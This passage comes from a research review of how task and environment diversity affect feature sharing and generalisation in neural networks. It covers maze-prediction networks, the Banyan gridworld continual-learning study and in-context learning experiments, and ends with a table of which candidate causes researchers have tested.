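In environment learning, the network builds its predictions from the context without identifying a stored environment. If moving forward from a certain place has led to a blue wall before, it predicts a blue wall there again. This method needs more context than recognition but works in any maze. Wang and colleagues derived an upper limit on each method's error. For environment learning, the limit is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the length of the context, so four times as much context halves it. The limit for recognition keeps an extra term for the difference between the new environment and the best stored match. Adding training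 environments makes recognition harder but does not affect the limit for environment learning.

Environment learning is the more shared solution because it uses one procedure for every maze. But the evidence that a particular network uses it is indirect. When the researchers shuffled some observations in the context, predictions worsened more for the network trained on 32,000 mazes, as expected if it relied more on context. The network's memory also formed separate clusters for four unseen mazes, which the researchers describe as an implicit spatial map. The clusters show that the memory differs between mazes, but it could differ without containing a map of any of them.

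The training sets differed in the number of frames per maze as well as the number of mazes. The total number of frames was fixed, so the set with more mazes had 10,000 frames per maze and the other had 2.5 million. Having more data on each maze could make it easier to memorise, regardless of how many mazes there were. The networks also used a form of linear attention, so a standard transformer might behave differently.

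### Agents that keep learning

Varied training can also help agents that act. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a gridworld where agents make a goal object by combining or transforming others. The layout, objects and recipe structure can vary separately. When an agent moved to a new set of tasks, its success dropped less if its earlier training had varied more in any of these ways. Only variety in recipe structure clearly improved its later performance on the original tasks. Seth and colleagues suggest this is because an agent can reuse the same order of steps across layouts and objects, while each recipe structure needs its own order.

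They then trained agents on ten sets of tasks in a row. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe structures per set, success at the end of each set rose from about 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With 256 of each, success levelled off at about 81%. But these agents' success on the first set rose from 77% to 93% without training on it again, so later training must have improved something that the first set also needed. Larger networks and a transformer agent showed the same pattern.

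With Atlantis, fine-tuning on distances taught the network about new cities without adding them to its common map. Banyan agents with varied training showed almost the opposite pattern, improving at what the task sets had in common but learning less about each new set. Seth and colleagues suspect that features learned early influence later learning, but they measured behaviour, so it remains unclear which features the agents shared.

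### Which causes have researchers tested?

These studies suggest several possible causes of sharing, but few experiments varied one cause alone.

| Possible cause | Did researchers vary it? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks or environments | Yes, in all the studies above | The data per task or the number of distinct examples usually changed too |
| Structure in common | Partly: Meng and colleagues removed a related task and varied the number of related pairs | Park's link between divergence and poor transfer is only a correlation |
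| Data per task | Rarely alone: Meng and colleagues doubled the training for one set of tasks | The test covered transfer to one new task |
| Context length | Yes: Wang and colleagues compared short and long training runs | They measured predictions, not features |
| Capacity | Only as a check by Park and by Seth and colleagues | Neither measured how sharing changes with size |

The effect of the number of tasks also appears in simpler problems where a transformer infers a rule from examples in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that more varied training consistently moved transformers from memorising to generalising. The change can be gradual, because a network may memorise some of its training tasks but not others. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that the share of training tasks memorised fell as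 the number of tasks grew.

The range of training tasks matters separately from their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each task as a direction in space. Transformers trained on directions around one pole could handle directions near the opposite pole only if the training directions extended about 120° from the first pole. On an ordinary sphere, that would cover three-quarters of the surface. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. Training on 8,000 similar environments worked about as well as training on 16 from a much wider range, and training on 8,000 from the wide range worked far better than either.

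The cart experiments also suggest that training length matters. When trained on only four environments, a network predicted unseen environments considerably better early in training than at the end. Long training on a small set of environments may therefore replace a general method with memorisation of that set. The same could happen in robot policies trained for a long time on small datasets, although the robot studies described earlier didn't isolate this cause.

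*Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) found that transformers needed enough examples in their context, both in training and in use, to perform well on new combinations of familiar steps. So an agent trained only on short episodes may never learn to use a long record of experience, even if its context has room for one.

Capacity is the least tested of these causes. In Park's study, a network with four times as many parameters had the same trouble with distances, so limited capacity doesn't explain that failure. But a smaller network might share more features across tasks, because it would have less room for separate solutions. Testing this would require training gridworld agents of several sizes on the same tasks and measuring how well their probes and steering directions transfer between tasks.
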